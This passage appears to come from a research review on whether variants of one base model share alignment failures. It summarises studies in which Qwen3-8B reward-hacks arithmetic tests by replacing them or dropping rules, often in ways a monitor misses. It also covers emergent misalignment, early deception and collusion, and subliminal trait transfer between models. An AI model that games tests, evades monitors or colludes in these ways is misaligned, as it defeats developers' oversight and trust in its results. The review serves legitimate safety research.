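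The monitor does not affect the reward for an attempt, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by completing a short program and returning it with a test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the replaced tests.

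With ordinary training, the model replaced the test in most attempts. Adding a penalty for flagged attempts stopped this, but the model then removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of attempts, which the monitor could not detect. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, but almost never cheated once the forget adapter was removed. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's on a version of the puzzles without opportunities to cheat. Using two adapters without routing gave similar accuracy, but the cheating rate was still about 22%.

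The penalty result also shows that two training objectives can make variants of one base model misbehave in different ways. This is a form of variety, but both variants still cheated, possibly on the same puzzles, since every puzzle allowed all three methods.

GRAFT is the best evidence here that late training can produce a well-behaved variant and a badly behaved one with the same pretrained weights. It removes a known fault, which is more useful than hoping some variants escape it by chance. But the monitor must catch at least some examples of the fault, and what the forget adapter learns from them must extend to the cases the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method can otherwise leave cheating in place. The monitor could not flag a scheming model that behaved perfectly throughout training.

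### Whether misaligned variants have the same fault

Researchers can make misaligned variants on purpose. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three adapters on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using harmful medical advice for one, risky financial advice for another and dangerous sports recommendations for the third. They then looked for the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the misalignment.

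They ranked 368 heads in each variant by how far each one pushed the base model's internal state towards the pattern associated with misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three variants. Random lists would almost never share even one, although some heads may rank high after any fine-tuning. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each variant's top five heads with those of the base model:

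| Harmful training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads therefore seem to cause part of the misalignment. Their outputs were also partly interchangeable between variants. However, the evidence comes from answers to only nine prompts and from variants trained with almost identical settings.

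Earlier work found that misaligned variants also have similar directions in their internal activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that those variants all came from one released checkpoint. The result is therefore more relevant to forked variants, which share a starting point, but it leaves open whether separately pretrained models would be less alike.

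Misaligned variants of one base model can also differ. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on two variants of the same base, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code variant's direction associated with misalignment from the medical-advice variant made the latter more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less so. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared answers to 24 questions and found that some questions may keep better scores across misaligned variants of one base, but that the patterns differ between variants.

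None of these studies measured how often variants aligned by different methods are misaligned together, which is the most important unknown for the proposal. Their variants became misaligned because researchers trained them on harmful data. For a closer test, researchers could start with an already misaligned base, apply a different alignment method to each copy, and record which copies still misbehave and on which prompts. Repeating this with a good base would show how often the same methods make it worse, and the two tests together would give both versions of ε.

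The late branches of the byte-level models differed little, which is discouraging for the proposal, but they were all trained further on the same objective. Variants trained with different alignment methods might differ more.

### Weaknesses that alignment methods share

Combining different methods adds little safety if they all fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines seven alignment methods for such shared weaknesses.

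They considered seven conditions that might defeat a method:

- developers who are unwilling to accept the costs of safety
- very high or suddenly increasing capabilities
- deception that emerges early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment
- tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform
- alignment training that generalises dangerously to new situations

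The table gives the number of conditions that Dung and Mai expect to be a problem for each method.

| Method | What it does | Works on a finished base | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Rewards answers that people prefer | Yes | 5 |
| RLAIF | Rewards answers that a model prefers under a constitution | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | Yes | 6 |
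| Representation engineering | Changes internal features linked to concepts such as honesty | Yes | 2 |
| Debate | Rewards the model that persuades a human judge | Unclear | 5, and 1 uncertain |
| Iterated amplification | Builds up a model's skills from subtasks that a person sets | Probably not | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not act | Probably not | 1, and 2 uncertain |

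(The paper's text also mentions deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, which would raise its count to four.)

The first three methods share five weaknesses, so using them on different forks may add little variety. Training forks on different constitutions would probably add even less, because each version is a form of RLAIF. Representation engineering differs more, but early deception and dangerous generalisation could defeat all four methods that work on a finished base. If a model has already learned to deceive by the end of pretraining, every fork starts with that problem, and late training may repair very few of them. Variety is unfavourable in this case because it hardly helps a bad base and can spoil a good one.

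Iterated amplification and Scientist AI also avoid most of the conditions, but they mostly build alignment into how a model acquires its abilities. A developer can't simply add them to an existing checkpoint, so using them to diversify an ensemble may again require separate training runs.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is based on judgement rather than experiments. Two methods with the same weakness might still fail in different cases. For instance, a method that looks at outputs might miss early deception that a method working on internal features could detect.

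### Traits that pass between variants

Variants can also become more alike after they split. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through training data unrelated to the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), models that preferred a particular colour generated number sequences. Other models fine-tuned on these sequences often became more likely to name the same colour, or a related one, as their favourite.

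If a developer uses one variant to write training data for the others, a misaligned variant might pass on its tendencies through text that looks harmless, and filtering out harmful content might not prevent this. Cloud and colleagues found the effect between models that share the same starting weights, as all forks of one base model do.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect between small Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, and between DataDecide models pretrained on different texts, so separate pretraining doesn't rule it out. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappeared when researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, and that it depended on details such as whether training and testing used the same system prompt.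 The two results could both be right if the training methods differed, but the size of the risk for forked variants is unclear. Developers could avoid this risk by not training variants on one another's outputs.

Models can also influence one another without training, for example by exchanging messages. If variants that communicate misbehave together, the cause may be their messages as well as tendencies in their shared weights.
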